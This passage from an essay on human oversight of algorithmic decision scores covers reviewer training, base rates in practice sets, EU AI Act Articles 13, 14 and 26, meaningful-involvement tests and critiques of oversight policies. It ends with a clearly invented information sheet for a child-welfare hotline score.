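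Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. That finding is useful to managers, but the trial tested whether people could fill in the template, not whether reviewers then made better decisions. The proposals for model cards and fact labels also relied on examples rather than experiments with reviewers.

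The evidence that some of this information helps reviewers is stronger than the evidence for any of the documents that contain it. The experiments on predicting demand and on describing a system's weak spots found benefits, but participants received a few relevant facts just before needing them. A clinician who has to find the same facts in a manual may benefit much less.

### Practice on cases with known answers

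Training can address the conditions that documents neglect, because trainees can practise noticing and interpreting signs of error. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare software failures during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly. This suggests that trainees should see a system fail as well as being told that it can.

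Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to choose training lessons. The software looked for groups of cases where people trusted an AI system too much or too little, described each group in words, and gave people examples to practise on with feedback. This practice raised accuracy by about 5 percent when people had to spot traffic lights in images, but made no clear difference on multiple-choice questions. People who received advice on when to trust the AI but had no practice did worse than people who had neither.

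But practice does not guarantee that people will use a warning well. In the house-price experiment, a single notice seemed to harm participants with less experience, even though they had practised with feedback.

The mix of right and wrong recommendations in practice cases also matters. Trainers who want to teach people to catch errors will be tempted to include many wrong ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, that 15 percent of recommendations on the job are wrong, and that 60 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones come with a thin file.

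| | Wrong recommendations with a thin file | Right recommendations with a thin file | Chance that a thin file means an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set: 50 wrong, 50 right | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Real work: 150 wrong, 850 right | 90 | 170 | 35% |

Trainees who see the practice set learn to override whenever the file is thin, which is the right rule for those 100 cases. But at work, about two in three of those overrides would be mistakes. The trainer can teach the signs of an error on a set full of errors, then finish with a realistic mix so that people also learn how rare errors are.

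A hotline also has trouble finding practice cases with known answers. Its most complete records come from reports that staff investigated, so a practice set built from them contains too few families that screeners judged safe. Trainers could add closed reports that the county has followed up through hospital records. They could also use faults such as the false zeros, since the right answer is in the original file and nobody has to wait two years for it.

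### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the duty to inform between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions for use that include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Providers need to describe the input or training data and the system's performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", and to supply information for interpreting the output only "where applicable".

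The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves open how much understanding is enough.

The article mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion or double counting. Training that covers only the danger of relying too much on recommendations gives reviewers a reason to correct more often, but doesn't help them choose which ones to correct. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can include a warning, but the deployer decides how much time a caseworker has for each file.

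The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the article does not specify what the training must contain. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions could create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

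Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, generally for at least six months. Six months is too short for a forecast like the AFST's, because an organisation that deletes its logs after that time can no longer compare a recommendation with what happened two years later. Article 26 does not require deployers to make that comparison or to tell reviewers the result.

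Article 13 does not fully cover two of the five questions, because its detailed list includes only what the provider tells the deployer. The policy in a recommendation often comes from the deployer, as does any record of how corrections turned out. The deployer has no similar list for its own reviewers, so a county could meet the letter of these articles and still leave its screeners guessing why the cutoff is 18.

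### The new dates

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Systems | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
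| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as many in employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring score without receiving the new instructions, as long as the developer doesn't significantly change its design.

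The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. One of two related changes in the Official Journal text, on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain regulated products where product law already gives equal protection. This power does not cover Article 26, so the duty to assign trained people would remain.

The other change weakens the general duty of AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators reasoned that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. But until December 2027, this weaker duty is the only one in the Act that comes close to requiring an employment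 office to train its caseworkers on a score.

### Meaningful involvement and the American rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. European regulators explained in guidelines revised in 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside this rule. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision.

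California's privacy regulator took the same approach in its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The first requirement is unusual because it makes knowledge about the system part of the definition. If the rules applied to courts, a judge who mistook a forecast of missed court dates for a forecast of new crimes would not meet it.

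These tests establish whether somebody really reviewed the case, not whether the review helped. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 850 are right, and each overrides 100. In one office, 80 of the overrides correct an error and 20 create one, leaving 910 right decisions. In the other, staff override at random, so 15 correct an error and 85 create one, leaving 780. Both offices could pass the tests if their staff read the files and have full authority. A firm might even cite its number of overrides to prove that its staff were involved, but that number is the same in both offices.

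The United States has a more detailed rule for health software. Under a 2024 regulation, developers who want federal certification for electronic health records must make plain-language information about predictive tools available to certain users. This information includes each tool's intended use, the patients it is for, its input features, how the developer tested its validity and fairness, and warnings about uses outside its scope. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health IT.

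The table compares the rules on the five questions. "Partly" means that a rule covers the subject only in some circumstances or only in general terms.

| Rule | What has it used? | What does it predict? | When is it wrong? | What policy does it carry? | How did corrections turn out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
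| AI Act, Article 26 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| EU and UK tests of meaningful involvement | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| California's definition | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| US health-IT rule of 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The empty last column is the most serious gap. A provider can describe a model's inputs before anyone uses it, but the results of corrections can be known only after reviewers have worked with the system and someone has followed up on the cases. None of these rules requires anyone to do that follow-up.

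### Can required review make matters worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool, answer critics by pointing to the person who is allowed to overrule it, and leave that person to take the blame when something goes wrong. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, similarly complained that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

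The tests of meaningful involvement strengthen this criticism. In Europe and California, a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the special rules on automated decisions, so the person it concerns can lose the protections in those rules. If the reviewer has authority and reads the file but can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, the person affected loses a legal safeguard and gets a review that doesn't help.

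Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. On a strict reading, a provider is in breach if no reasonable reviewer could correct its system. But a regulator would have to prove that reviewers fail, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to collect the necessary figures.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that poorly arranged oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent, and they treat oversight as one safeguard among several. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so simply having a reviewer present would not be enough.

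The evidence also suggests that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. It fits most of the bail judges, but the Colorado child-welfare teams, who knew the score left out the report they had just heard, did better with the score than without it. His criticism is strongest where the reviewer has nothing to add or no time to add it, and better documents won't help much in those cases.

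Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight with evidence before using them, and to submit that justification to democratic review. This is demanding, but the Colorado and Northampton trials show that a county can produce such evidence. Without it, a carefully completed form, like the presence of a reviewer, may lead an auditor to believe that somebody is in control even if nobody is.

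### An information sheet for a hotline score

The sheet below is for an imaginary county that uses a score like the AFST, and all its facts and figures are invented. An entry marked "tested" gives a kind of information or instruction that improved people's decisions in at least one experiment. The other entries are supported only by argument or by evidence too weak to show a benefit.

| Entry | Wording for the screener | Basis |
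|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 3, in use since 1 March. Throw away older sheets. | Argument |
| Target and time span | The chance that a court will order this child's removal from home within two years. The score does not measure danger today. | Argument |
| Scale | About 45 in 100 children with a score of 20 are later removed, 15 in 100 with a score of 15, and 1 in 100 with a score of 5. | Argument |
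| Inputs used | Number and dates of earlier reports, broad type of allegation, ages, birth records, this county's jail and probation records, use of county services, address. | Tested, with mixed results |
| Inputs not used | The caller's account of what happened, who lives in the home now, records from other counties, income. | Tested, with mixed results |
| Facts already reflected | Address and use of services carry most of the information that income would add. Do not adjust for poverty. | Argument |
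| How to depart from the score | Start from the score. Change your view only because of facts it lacks, and note which ones. | Tested |
| Known failures | Too low for families who moved here in the past two years. Too high when several reports concern one incident. If the screen shows no earlier reports but the file contains some, ignore the score and call the data team. | Tested |
| Policy and threshold | At 18 or above, investigate unless a supervisor approves closing. The county chose 18 because it has enough staff to visit the highest-scoring 15 percent by default. | Argument |
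| Objections to the policy | Record "policy" as your reason. The screening manager reviews these reasons every month. | Argument |
| Results of past overrides | Last year staff closed 230 reports with scores of 18 or above. Serious harm followed within six months in 3 of the 120 closed because a dangerous relative had left the home, and in 14 of the 110 closed because the caller seemed unreliable. | Weak evidence |

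The instruction to depart from the score only because of private information comes from the work on predicting demand, and the entry on failures comes from the experiment on describing weak spots. Neither study involved child-protection staff, so "tested" is a limited claim here. The list of inputs helped people predicting demand but did not clearly help those pricing houses. Reminders shown with every house looked more promising than a single notice, so the county should put the unused inputs on the screen beside each score as well as on the sheet.

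The overrides entry has the weakest support relative to the work it requires. It rests mainly on the study of pharmaceutical forecasters, which had no comparison group. The county would have to record a reason for every override, then search hospital and police records for harm to children whose cases it had closed. Screeners would then learn that doubts about a caller have been a much poorer reason for closing a report than knowledge of who lives in the home. They would need to treat this comparison with some caution, because the two sets of families may have differed in other ways.

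The sheet names inputs without giving their weights. This reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk that staff will use it to manipulate the score, which was Allegheny's worry. An outdated sheet could do more damage. When Allegheny added the allegation to its model, the previous month's sheet would still have listed it as an unused input, leading staff to count it twice.
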